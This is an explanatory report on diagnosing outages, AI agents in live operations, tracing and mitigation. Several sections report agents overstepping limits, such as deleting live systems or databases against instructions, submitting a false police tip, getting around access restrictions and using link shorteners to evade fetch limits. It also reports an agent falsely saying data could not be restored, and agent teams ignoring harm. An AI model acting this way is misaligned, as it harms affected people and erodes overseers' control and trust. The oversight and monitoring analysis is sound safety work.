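If engineers believe half of the wrong answers, and each time lose an hour to a useless repair before they start searching, a wrong answer adds 82 minutes on average instead of 52. The more accurate agent still brings the average down to about 17 minutes. But an agent that is right only 29 percent of the time, the best result on the hardest train-ticket faults, raises it to 64 minutes, which is longer than the engineers would take alone. Under these assumptions, an agent must be right at least 44 percent of the time to save time.

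An hour can also be far too low. During the Kinesis outage, acting on a wrong guess would have doubled the recovery time. Engineers who are out of practice may accept more wrong answers. An agent that shows complete evidence makes checking its answer faster and more reliable. In the currency case, an engineer could confirm the diagnosis by comparing two short lists of labels.

The calculation also assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail on any incident. It probably fails most often on unusual incidents, which also take people longest to diagnose. A team could therefore come to trust its agent after it succeeds on dozens of 20-minute incidents, then get its first wrong answer at the start of a 10-hour one.

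## Are failures caused by AI agents harder to trace?

Too few cases are public to establish whether failures caused by AI agents are harder to trace, and most accounts don't show how long it took to find the cause. In the best-documented cases, people were slow to notice that an AI agent had done something wrong, but they could see what it had done once they found the record of its actions. Experiments suggest that finding the cause is harder when several agents share a task, partly because the harm may not come from any one agent's mistake.

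### Documented cases

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, went down in part of China. The Financial Times reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and linked it to Kiro, Amazon's AI programming tool. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* says the newspaper relied on four unnamed people, one of whom said engineers had let the agent resolve a problem "without intervention". According to The Decoder, the newspaper reported that Kiro had decided to delete the system and recreate it.

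Amazon rejects this account. It blames a misconfigured access role and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It calls the event extremely limited because it affected one service in one of 39 regions and no customer asked about it. *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, a repost of the newspaper's story, reports that Amazon said Kiro asks for authorization by default, but this engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

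Much of this dispute is about which condition to call the cause. If the newspaper is right about the deletion, it required both the permissions and Kiro's use of them. Amazon's comparison with a manual action doesn't show whether an engineer with the same permissions would have chosen to delete a live system. AWS never published its internal report, so outsiders don't know how long engineers took to trace the fault. Rebuilding the system may have taken most of the 13 hours.

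The newspaper also reported a second incident involving an AI tool. Amazon first said the incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the incident happened elsewhere in Amazon, but Amazon gave no details in its reply.

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that an agent made by Replit, a programming platform, had deleted his live database after he told it to make no more changes. He was working with the agent at the time, so the cause was easy to find. The greater danger was that the agent wrongly told him he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised to separate test databases from live ones.

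A false police tip went unnoticed for much longer. Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July 2026, the model came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the site described no suspect. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had forbidden Claude to log in, buy anything or enter personal data, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

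The police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Nothing in their own systems had failed, so they had no reason to look for it. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. They put the delay in detecting and reporting it at two months and called the delay "unacceptable".

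Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups this case with three other kinds of behaviour. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on the pages it could fetch. Anthropic says the known cases did minimal harm. The shortened links could make tracing harder, because a log of an agent's requests might show the shortening service instead of the intended site.

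### The outages of November 2026

No AI agent is known to have caused the outages that hit several large organizations in November 2026. Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, went down for nearly a day on 12 November, leaving 450 million users without their inboxes. The next day, a router problem in Arkansas disrupted radar data and aircraft communications at the Federal Aviation Administration, which led to more than 12,000 flight cancellations. A few days later, several applications used by United Airlines pilots went down for 30 minutes, and a classified network at the National Security Agency failed on 17 November. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that US officials ruled out cyberattacks.

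AI may have contributed indirectly. AI models had found thousands of security flaws in the preceding months, and administrators had to install more patches with less time to prepare each one. Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, said the authorities believed this increase in patching had caused the disruptions.

His explanation fits some of the outages better than others. Microsoft blamed two bugs. One had appeared only the day before, which is consistent with a fault in a new patch, but the other had gone undetected for three months. Deutscher does not report that either bug came from a security patch, or that anyone had recently updated the faulty router. So far, the link to AI is an official's general explanation, without published evidence for each outage.

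### What makes an agent's actions hard to trace

Amazon employees told the Financial Times that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them, with the same permissions. If a log records only whose account issued a command, it will show the engineer's name beside an action the agent chose. Responders would then question the engineer, who may not know about it. In the two incidents the employees described, the engineers did not need a second person's approval, so no colleague would have known about the change either.

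Agents also behave differently from one run to the next, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and left the model's internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, Claude acted outside the test in ways that affected real people and organizations.

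At that rate, a responder who repeated the task three times would have a 49 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong (34/43, cubed). It would take 13 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one such action. If the agent misbehaved in only one run in 100, it would take 299 runs. Even then, the responder might see a different action from the one that did the damage. Ordinary software can be just as hard to test when a fault depends on timing, like the race condition at AWS. The record of the original run can still show what an agent did, even if nobody can reproduce the failure.

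When several agents work on one system, that record may not be enough, because one agent's actions can depend on another's. In the UK institute's tests, copies of Mythos 5 coordinated across separate runs through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. In a cyberattack that OpenAI described at a security conference in 2026, an agent reasoned that it should continue because its peers were taking part. An investigator would need more than that agent's record to find out how the attack had started.

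More changes also mean more possible causes to check. With the fourfold increase that Google's engineers expect, a company that now makes 100 changes in the hour before an incident would make 400. If engineers could undo the changes in groups, they would need only about two more tests to find the bad one. If they had to examine them one at a time, the search would take four times as long as it does now.

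Faults would also overlap more often. Suppose one change a day causes an hour-long failure at a company. When a failure starts, the chance that an earlier one is still going on is about 4 percent. If the company makes four times as many changes and the same share of them fail, that chance rises to about 15 percent. Roblox's engineers faced two faults at once during their three-day outage.

### Searching the agents' records

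An agent's software can save every command the agent runs, every result it receives and the reasoning it writes. Investigators rarely have such a complete record of a human engineer's work, so they have to reconstruct the engineer's reasons from chat messages and memory. For example, Anthropic could publish the exact words of the false police tip and the instructions that had failed to prevent it.

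But people have to know which records to read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

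Anthropic used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents. The agents missed a set of transcripts, which the company came across in August 2026 while gathering material for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. That set contained a fourth incident from January, so the evidence had existed for about seven months before anyone recognized it.

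Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious. A person reading one flagged transcript a minute would need more than 17 years without a break, so a search on this scale depends on AI. If the reviewing model shares a blind spot with the model that made a mistake, it could miss the mistake too.

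### Finding the faulty step

Once investigators have the right record, they still have to find where the run went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could do this. Their data set, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents took turns working on a question, for example by searching the web or reading files. The models had to name the agent responsible and the step at which it made the decisive error:

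decisive error = the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success

Three experts found these errors by reading the logs. They spent 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure. Each was unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their own answers, and they settled those cases by discussion. Nobody had introduced the faults deliberately, so the "correct" answers are the experts' judgements about what would have happened.

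The researchers tried three methods, mainly with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. The model read the whole log at once, judged one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly decided which half of the log contained the error. The table gives averages over two types of system, with and without the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
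| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Random guessing | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The best method for finding the agent that caused a failure was right about half the time, but no method found the step that caused it much more often than guessing. Guessing did fairly well because many logs were short. Automatically assembled systems took at most ten steps. In a more realistic, human-designed system, runs took up to 130 steps, and the best method found the right step in only 8.8 percent of cases. All three methods scored close to zero on the longest logs.

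Halving the log did poorly because one wrong decision sends the rest of the search into the wrong half. It found the right step in 6.9 percent of runs of the human-designed system. Searching a log of 64 steps takes six halvings, and if each were right only about 64 percent of the time, the search would succeed at about that rate of 6.9 percent.

An approximate answer would still save a responder a lot of reading. When the model read the whole log, it came within five steps of the error in 43 percent of runs of the human-designed system. Combining two methods raised the share of exact answers from 7.9 to 12.3 percent. The model first picked an agent from the whole log, then checked only that agent's steps. All three methods also correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often. Engineers could use that to decide which agent to improve, even if they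 could not trust the answer for a single failure.

OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which reason at length before answering, did not consistently do better than GPT-4o. These figures are from 2025 and probably understate what the best models of late 2026 could do, because newer models have become much better at finding faults in ordinary software.

### Failures without a single mistake

A team of agents can do harm even when each agent does its own job correctly. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams that ran on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging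 one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the safety target meant treating at least 27 of them, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost.

Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, and each programmer built one part of the program. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for those built by single agents. The difference was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and five or less for the other two. In a second task, the agents built a program to recommend news articles, and the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest difference this time, at 3 points, while the other models' teams did 12 to 17 points worse than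 single agents. A model that works safely in a team on one task may not do so on another.

The researchers had another Claude model read the transcripts to see what the teams had done differently. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished sepsis program on real data and less likely to notice that it would harm patients. When they did notice, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility when it happens among people.

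Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams in the sepsis task. The difference shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. This is good evidence that the missing checks mattered, although the model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels. The link was weaker in the news task, where these behaviours consistently explained part of the difference for only one model.

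A failure like this doesn't fit Zhang and colleagues' question. A programmer agent that wrote its part as instructed may have made no mistake at any step, and a test that nobody ran doesn't appear in the log. Any of the nine agents could have run the test, so an investigator could blame all of them or none.

Letting the agents talk in a group chat or review one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to combine a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it. With both, teams were usually about as safe as single agents. A safety lead could also make tracing easier, because investigators would know which agent's record should contain the missing check. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and they chose tasks on which earlier work had found teams less safe, so the results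 don't show how often teams are less safe than single agents in live operations.

### Does AI-written software cause more incidents?

In Surfing Complexity's *Life comes at you fast*, Lorin Hochstein doubts that AI programming has made software more reliable so far, even if it has made programmers much more productive. He gives two examples from spring 2026. The availability of Anthropic's Claude Code had fallen below 99 percent over 60 days, or more than 14 hours of disruption, though it was at least 99 percent over 90 days. Hochstein admits that such figures are a poor guide. GitHub, where programmers store and share code, had published two explanations of its recent outages within six weeks.

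GitHub's chief technology officer, Vlad Fedorov, attributes much of the strain to a surge in AI-driven activity. A single proposed code change can involve storage, search, permissions, databases and many other systems, so one slow system can affect several products while retries add to the load. Hochstein expects GitHub to need new designs for parts of its system, which will take time. Until they are ready, the system runs close to its limits, and outages take engineers away from work that would prevent further outages.

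Load was the main problem in both examples. Claude Code's creator also blamed Anthropic's availability problems on demand that grew faster than expected. A surge of users can overwhelm a service whether people or AI wrote its code, so neither example shows that AI writes worse software.

Amazon disagrees and told reporters that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. It can check its own records, but it also sells Kiro, and The Decoder reports no figures to support the statement. A better argument is that AI finds flaws that engineers can then repair, so the extra patching may eventually make systems more reliable. In the meantime, Prince Kohli, who runs a software-testing company, warns that businesses are installing fixes without fully understanding how they will affect connected systems. His company stands to gain from that concern, but his warning is consistent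 with Clayton's explanation of the November outages.

AI-written software may also be harder to diagnose, because few of the injected faults showed up in the telemetry of services that coding agents had written. But small changes can be hard to trace whoever makes them. In April 2026, the social network Bluesky had an outage after it introduced an internal service that made fewer than three calls a second. Some of those calls asked for 15,000 to 20,000 items at once, and each item could open its own connection to a cache. The connections used up the available port numbers, and the resulting errors filled the servers' memory. A responder who looked for a rise in requests would have missed the new service. Surfing Complexity does not link the fault to AI, but a company that adds many more such services will have more chances to make a similar mistake.

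Neither Hochstein nor Amazon gives the numbers that could settle their disagreement. A company would have to compare incidents per thousand changes for AI-written and human-written code, using changes of similar difficulty, and record how long each diagnosis took. Both sides could be right. If AI quadrupled the number of changes and halved the share that cause an incident, each change would be safer, but responders would have twice as many incidents to diagnose.

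## What must overseers be able to see?

An overseer, the person with the authority to stop or correct an automated system, needs measurements that differ depending on the fault, and collecting more of the same data may not provide them. When the system is an AI agent, the overseer also needs to know what the agent changed and how to reverse it. In experiments so far, people who could read an agent's plans and reasoning still missed many of its mistakes.

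### When two faults look the same

"Observability" has an exact meaning in control theory, the mathematics of regulating machines, though engineers often use the word loosely. IEEE, an engineers' association, calls a system observable if different starting states always produce distinguishable outputs. A system's state is the minimum information about its past needed to predict its future. Rudolf Kalman introduced the concept of observability in 1960.

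*Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) formally defines complete observability for linear systems, in which separate effects add up. A linear system is not completely observable if a change of coordinates can split its state into two groups of variables, where the second group affects neither the first nor the outputs. One example is a circuit with a coil and a capacitor. If the two are matched, the current into the circuit depends only on the difference between the coil's magnetic flux and the capacitor's charge. In suitable units, a flux of 5 and a charge of 3 give the same current as a flux of 3 and a charge of 1, however long anyone measures.

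The online shop can have the same problem. Suppose checkout has become 400 milliseconds slower, and a responder can measure only this total. The payment service adds a delay of x₁ and the accounts service a delay of x₂:

x₁ + x₂ = 400

The whole delay could come from payment (400 and 0) or from accounts (0 and 400). If both delays stay constant, further readings only repeat the same equation. Kalman's test for a system with fixed rules amounts to checking whether the readings supply as many independent equations as there are unknown states. Here they supply one equation for two unknowns.

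Later readings help if the two faults develop differently. Suppose a delay in payment comes from a queue that halves every minute, while a delay in accounts is permanent. After one minute, the total is:

½x₁ + x₂

A reading of 200 would mean that payment caused the delay, and a reading of 400 would mean that accounts caused it. A reading of 300 would mean that each had added 200 at first. But the responder has to know how each fault behaves to interpret the reading. Timing the accounts service separately is simpler because it gives x₂ directly.

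Engineers can't apply Kalman's test directly to a cloud service, because they don't know its equations and it rarely behaves linearly. But they can look for a measurement that would differ between the most likely faults. When the cache broke at Anthropic, Palcuie's graph showed requests and errors rising together, as they might when customer traffic surges. Claude diagnosed a capacity shortage, and Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. A count of how often the cache supplied a stored result would probably have shown which explanation was right, whereas more readings of requests and errors would not have.

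Breaking down a total can also distinguish between two explanations. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at Amazon that looked like a capacity problem affecting a whole AI model. The Kiro team's agent matched every error with the record of where its request had gone and found that 96.5 percent of the errors came from just two of the isolated groups of servers. The overall error rate could not have shown this.

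### Following one request

Traces break down the time spent on a single request. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes the system that made tracing routine at Google. Dapper resembled earlier research systems, but by the time of the paper it had been running for over two years, and nearly every live program at Google supported it.

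Dapper records each piece of work as a "span", with a start time, an end time, the request's trace identifier and the identifier of the span that caused it. Software can assemble the spans into a tree even if they come from thousands of machines, much as it orders the calls in Alibaba's records. Google put the tracing code into a few libraries that almost all its programs already used, so most developers didn't have to add anything. Before Dapper, even the most experienced engineers routinely guessed wrong about why a complex web search was slow. The traces showed that most of the slow searches had run into network trouble.

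Many companies now use OpenTelemetry, a free standard for traces, metrics and logs that lets them change analysis tools without rewriting their programs. CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (2026) marked the standard as ready for widespread use. OpenTelemetry has also added profiling, still at an early stage, which records where a program spends its time. A profile might have explained the 250-millisecond gap in the trace of Google's slow App Engine application.

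Palcuie works with systems that run in different clouds and keep different kinds of logs, linked only by a trace identifier. He used to open each system's logs in a separate window, but now he gives Claude one failed request and has it build a timeline. The timeline might show that the request passed through three servers before a ten-second limit expired at the API, the service that receives customers' requests. In that case, the API reported the error, but the delay arose somewhere behind it. He still has to check some of what Claude tells him.

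### Changes and dependencies

A trace shows where a request failed, but often not what changed beforehand. At Anthropic, engineers are constantly releasing services, changing settings and switching features on or off. Palcuie and his colleagues built a single tracker for the big changes across the company. He gives Claude the time window of an incident, and Claude finds the deployments in it and looks for code changes that might affect the failing part. The tracker leaves out minor events because, at 100 events a second, a list covering one hour would have 360,000 entries. Palcuie treats the results as possible causes, and has to stop Claude from announcing that it has found the root cause.

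Past outages suggest what such a tracker must include. A list of software releases would have missed the change to database permissions at Cloudflare and the policy update at Google Cloud. A list covering only the past hour would have missed the streaming feature at Roblox, which engineers had switched on a day earlier.

The responder also needs a current map of which services depend on which, to tell a faulty service from those it affects. Sigelman and colleagues found that they could not draw one from configuration files alone, because the dependencies kept changing. Atlassian's engineers explain in an article for CNCF that the company builds its map from traces of live traffic. When an incident begins, software uses the map to narrow the search from hundreds of services to tens, then looks for unusual behaviour in each. If service A calls service B, and B became abnormal first, B is more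 likely to be the origin.

This rule suits faults that spread within seconds or minutes. Atlassian's software typically groups events that occur within five minutes of each other, but Lambda's memory shortage began an hour after the first Kinesis alarms. The map also lacks any connection that the traces miss, and *Backstitch* found breaks in the traces of almost 60 percent of one company's services. Two services can also affect each other without any calls, for example by competing for the same machine. Atlassian gives no figures for how often its method finds the right service.

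### What users experience

During a gray failure, all these records can look normal while users have problems, so Google also looks for signs of outages in what users write. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe Detectr, an AI system that collects social media posts, support requests and forum messages. It removes irrelevant posts, groups those that seem to describe the same problem, discards unconvincing groups and writes a report for the responsible team.

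Detectr was the main way that Google's teams learned of many outages, and the company credits it with sparing customers hundreds of hours of disruption in total. Google does not give a false alarm rate. Detectr depends on people noticing a problem and complaining. The Philadelphia police could not have complained about Claude's false tip, since they didn't know about it.

### A record of what an agent did

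An overseer therefore needs a record of an agent's actions even when nobody has reported any harm. Papapanagiotou and colleagues set out what Google requires of agents that work on its live systems:

- Each agent has its own identity, separate from any person's, and receives only the permissions it needs, when it needs them.
- A permanent record lets authorized people reconstruct everything the agent did.
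- Before a change, software checks that its purpose is to deal with an open incident.
- The agent logs the evidence it used, the explanations it considered, its reasons for choosing an action and its confidence.
- Every tool that an agent uses must offer a dry run, which predicts the effect of an action without carrying it out.

When an agent has its own identity, the changes it chooses no longer appear beside an engineer's name, and the overseer can list everything else that agent changed. Google's agents submit their changes to another program, which runs the safety checks, makes each change and monitors whether it worked. That program gives the overseer a source of information besides the agent's own account. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) notes that an AI's written reasoning may not be a full record of why it acted.

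Evidence is easier to check than reasoning. Papapanagiotou (2025) asked in conference slides that agents cite a source for any claim. Somarouthu writes that every claim the Kiro team's agent posts links to the query behind it, so an engineer who doubts a figure can rerun the query. Rerunning it can confirm the figure, but not the conclusion drawn from it. A link to Anthropic's graph of rising requests would have been accurate, but the diagnosis of a capacity shortage would still have been wrong.

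The team also logs every step, and 96.9 percent of the agent's tool calls only read data. An overseer looking for something to undo can start with the other 3.1 percent, which would be about 31 calls in a run of 1,000.

### Undoing one bad action in five minutes

Suppose an agent in the online shop finds that the accounts database is overloaded and lowers the number of connections it accepts. Payments then start to fail because they wait too long for a connection. The overseer would need a record like this one:

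| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identity | Database agent, run 4182, with permissions for incident 311 |
| Time | 14:02:10 |
| Action | Accounts database: lowered maximum connections from 200 to 80 |
| Purpose | Reduce the load on the processor |
| Evidence | Link to a query showing processor use of 93 percent from 13:50 to 14:00 |
| Predicted effect | Processor use below 70 percent, no rise in failed payments |
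| Measured effect | Processor use of 61 percent, failed payments up from 0.2 to 9 percent |
| Reversal | Restore the limit of 200; nobody has changed it since |

An alarm based on shoppers' failed payments sounds at 14:05, and the overseer has five minutes:

1. In the first minute, the overseer opens the timeline of changes. It has six entries for the past 15 minutes, and the dependency map shows that only two of them could affect payments.
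2. In the second minute, the overseer reads both records. The agent predicted no rise in failed payments, but they rose just after its change.
3. In the third minute, the overseer opens the trace of a failed payment and sees that almost the whole second went on waiting for a database connection.
4. In the fourth minute, a dry run confirms that restoring the old limit would change nothing else, and the overseer restores it.
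5. In the fifth minute, the overseer checks that payments are succeeding again.

The overseer still doesn't know why the database was overloaded, and the original problem may return. But the payments work, and there is now time to look for the cause.

Each missing item would slow the task. The overseer would have to find out what the old limit had been if the record left it out. Without the run number, it would be hard to tell whether the agent had made other changes for the same reason. If the agent had deleted data, the record would also have to identify a usable backup.

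The trace must also arrive in time. Sigelman and colleagues report that half of Dapper's data reached the central store in under 15 seconds, but about a quarter of the time, the slowest 2 percent could take many hours. Engineers in a hurry could read traces directly from the machines within seconds.

### Does seeing an agent's steps help people catch its errors?

Many agents show people a running log of their plans, actions and reasons. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of such logs, with 12 people in each, using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that can operate a web browser. In the first, people worked on three tasks with the agent and could read its steps and see screenshots. Of the 31 attempts that didn't run out of time or hit technical errors, 16 produced wrong results. One person ordering a pizza read in the log that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed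 it, but the cart held only two. The study had no comparison group without the log, so it can't show whether the log helped.

In the second study, people judged whether the agent's finished answers were correct, using one of three kinds of summary. They found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary based on the task's specification. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

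For the third study, the researchers designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, by 0.65 standard deviations. Their accuracy rose by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers did not consider meaningful, though a study of 12 people could easily miss a moderate gain. With the new display, people who missed an error were also more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. This is worrying because an overseer who is sure that an agent's repair was correct will look for the fault elsewhere.

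People are much better at catching faulty work when it visibly fails. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent produced correct code, code with a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks, or code that failed them. Participants readily caught the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only general checks or never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect, while others misread the evidence they had.

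This suggests that software could compare the predicted effect in an agent's record with what happened and sound an alarm if they differed, which would make some hidden errors visible. In the payment example, the alarm could have alerted the overseer directly to the agent's change, but only if the agent had predicted something about payments. Neither group of researchers tested such an alarm, and their participants were doing everyday web and programming tasks, not handling outages.

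Earlier studies cited in *From Review to Reuse* (2026) found that more detail can make an agent harder to understand. The paper recommends an overview that lets people open individual steps when they need to. It also cites a finding that developers did little real-time monitoring of coding agents and mostly reviewed the work afterwards. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing the output can't reliably catch an agent's errors, and that people need to supervise while it works. But constant supervision is hard to sustain because, as Bainbridge pointed out, people can't watch a quiet display attentively for long. Alarms and approval requests for risky changes would direct their attention to the moments that need it.

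An agent's account may also leave out an important choice, such as departing from its instructions or filling a gap in them with an assumption. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents a test of whether monitoring systems can find such omissions and locate evidence that the user can check.

### The limits of telemetry

During an outage, the decisive record may be hard to find among hundreds of others. Howard's team at AWS took 15 minutes to find one such alarm. Reading 300 alarms at ten seconds each would take 50 minutes. Atlassian's software combines repeated failures, so a responder sees one entry showing that a pattern occurred 47 times in five minutes. But it recognizes a pattern by the order in which services fail, so it could combine two different faults that spread along the same path.

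Operators also discard most traces to save resources. When Sigelman and colleagues traced every request in a web search cluster, average response times rose by 16.3 percent. The first live version of Dapper traced only one request in 1,024, which had no measurable effect on speed. If a fault affects n requests, the chance of capturing at least one of them is:

1 − (1023/1024)ⁿ

With 100 failed requests, the chance of tracing at least one is about 9 percent. It takes about 3,070 failures to reach 95 percent. A busy service may produce that many in seconds, while a quiet one may not produce them in a day. Google therefore began adjusting the sampling rate to the traffic, so that quiet services could trace a larger share of their requests, or even all.

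Operators can also wait until a request has finished and keep every trace that ends in an error. This method would still discard the trace of a wrong answer from an AI model if the service returned a success code. Sampling is unsuitable for an agent's changes to a live system, because a harmful change may happen only once, and keeping one trace in 1,024 would almost certainly miss it.

Even with sampling, Dapper produced more than a terabyte of data a day, and engineers wanted to keep it for at least two weeks. A full record would have been about a thousand times as large as one made at the original sampling rate. Google stored only some of the sampled traces. Software converted each trace identifier into a number between 0 and 1 and kept the trace only if the number was below a cut-off. All the spans of a request share one identifier, so the software kept or discarded each trace as a whole.

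Privacy rules limit the records further. Dapper stored the names of calls but not their contents, because engineers looking into a slow service might not be entitled to see users' data. But diagnosis sometimes depends on the contents. In the fraud case that Palcuie describes, Claude read the failing requests and found that about 200 accounts were each sending exactly 22 images. A trace with only call names would have shown a server error but no sign of fraud. Developers at Google could add specific details to their traces, but they had to know in advance which details would be useful. Probably no one would have thought to record the number of images in a request.

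Telemetry also takes resources from the system it measures. If tracing slowed the accounts service by 16.3 percent, a lookup that normally takes 0.9 seconds would take 1.05 and exceed the payment service's one-second limit. Dapper's designers gave its collection program the lowest priority on each machine and made it possible to switch tracing off. The engineers in the Logstash incident had no such protection, and undelivered log records nearly halted their server.

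Diagnostic agents add to this load because they can send many queries at once to databases and monitoring systems that are already under strain. Google requires rate limits for each agent. Atlassian, which wants to let an agent request more telemetry during an incident, also considers such limits necessary.

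## Can overseers stop the damage before they know the cause?

The overseer who restored the database's connection limit stopped the payment failures without learning why the database was overloaded. Responders to real outages can often do the same if they know roughly what kind of failure it is and someone has already built and tested a way to stop the damage.

### Actions that need only a partial diagnosis

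In an article for O'Reilly, Google reliability engineer Jennifer Mace uses the term "generic mitigation" for an action that reduces the harm from many kinds of outage and that responders can take without fully understanding the one they face. She recommends investing in a few good ones because that is far easier than speeding up diagnosis.

| Action | What it needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
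| Undo a recent change | An earlier version that still works with today's data | The fault is older, or newer changes depend on the one at fault |
| Move traffic away | A healthy site with room for more traffic | The fault follows, or the extra traffic overloads the second site |
| Shed load | A tested way to reject requests or do less work for each | Engineers have to invent it during the outage, or callers keep retrying |
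| Switch off a feature | A switch that works while the service is failing | Other code expects the feature to be there |
| Pause automation | People who can do its work in the meantime | The automation was keeping the system running |

Mace gives an example of moving traffic for the wrong reason. A new release causes errors on one copy of a service, and the responders send its traffic elsewhere. Half an hour later, the next copy receives the same release and starts to fail too. If the responders knew the release was bad, they would roll it back instead.

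Overseers also need enough spare capacity for the action they take. If three sites each run at 60 percent of capacity, emptying one raises the other two to 90 percent. If they run at 70 percent, emptying one raises the others to 105 percent and starts a second outage.

An Azure outage in Sweden on 29 September 2026 shows how long responders can spend on actions that don't address the cause. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history*, a routine deployment had emptied the caches of an internal service, and requests to a service behind it rose to about 20 times the normal level. That service ran out of network connections. Its health check required a database connection, so healthy machines failed the check and automation kept restarting them. Each restart increased the load on the others.

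Engineers added copies of the service, then more processing power and memory, with little effect. At 15:40 they changed the health check so that it no longer needed the database, and by 15:58 customers' requests were succeeding again. They did not find out where the extra traffic had come from until 16:30, so they stopped the damage before they knew what had started it. They did so only after more than five hours, once they understood the restarts that were sustaining the damage.

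A mitigation can also do more damage than the original fault. In *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, Walcer, Guliani and colleagues recall a 15-minute YouTube outage in 2016 during which Google's engineers tried a risky way of shedding load and set off a cascading failure. They conclude that responders should take greater risks only in more severe outages, and should test their recovery methods before an emergency. Mace agrees about testing. In her experience, far too many teams believe they can safely return to an earlier version and discover during an outage that they can't.

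### Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025

Seventeen days after its November outage, Cloudflare had another, which lasted 25 minutes. Cloudflare (2025) published a report the same day.

Cloudflare's firewall holds part of each request in memory to check it for attacks. Soon after a serious vulnerability came to light in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, engineers began gradually enlarging this memory buffer from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte to protect more customers. Partway through, they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger buffer. No customer traffic depended on the tool, so they turned it off.

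They did this with a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling a faulty rule. The switch used a configuration system that sends settings to every server within seconds, without stages. The engineers followed the standard procedure, and Cloudflare had used the switch in several earlier incidents, but never on an "execute" rule, which runs another set of rules. The program correctly skipped the rule, then tried to look up the results the rule would have produced. There were none, so the program failed and visitors received an error.

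Cloudflare sent out the setting at 08:47 UTC, and it had reached the whole network by 08:48. Automated alerts led the company to declare an incident at 08:50. Engineers reversed the setting at 09:11, and all traffic was back to normal by 09:12. The fault affected websites that used both the old version of Cloudflare's proxy and its standard set of firewall rules. These sites received about 28 percent of the company's web traffic.

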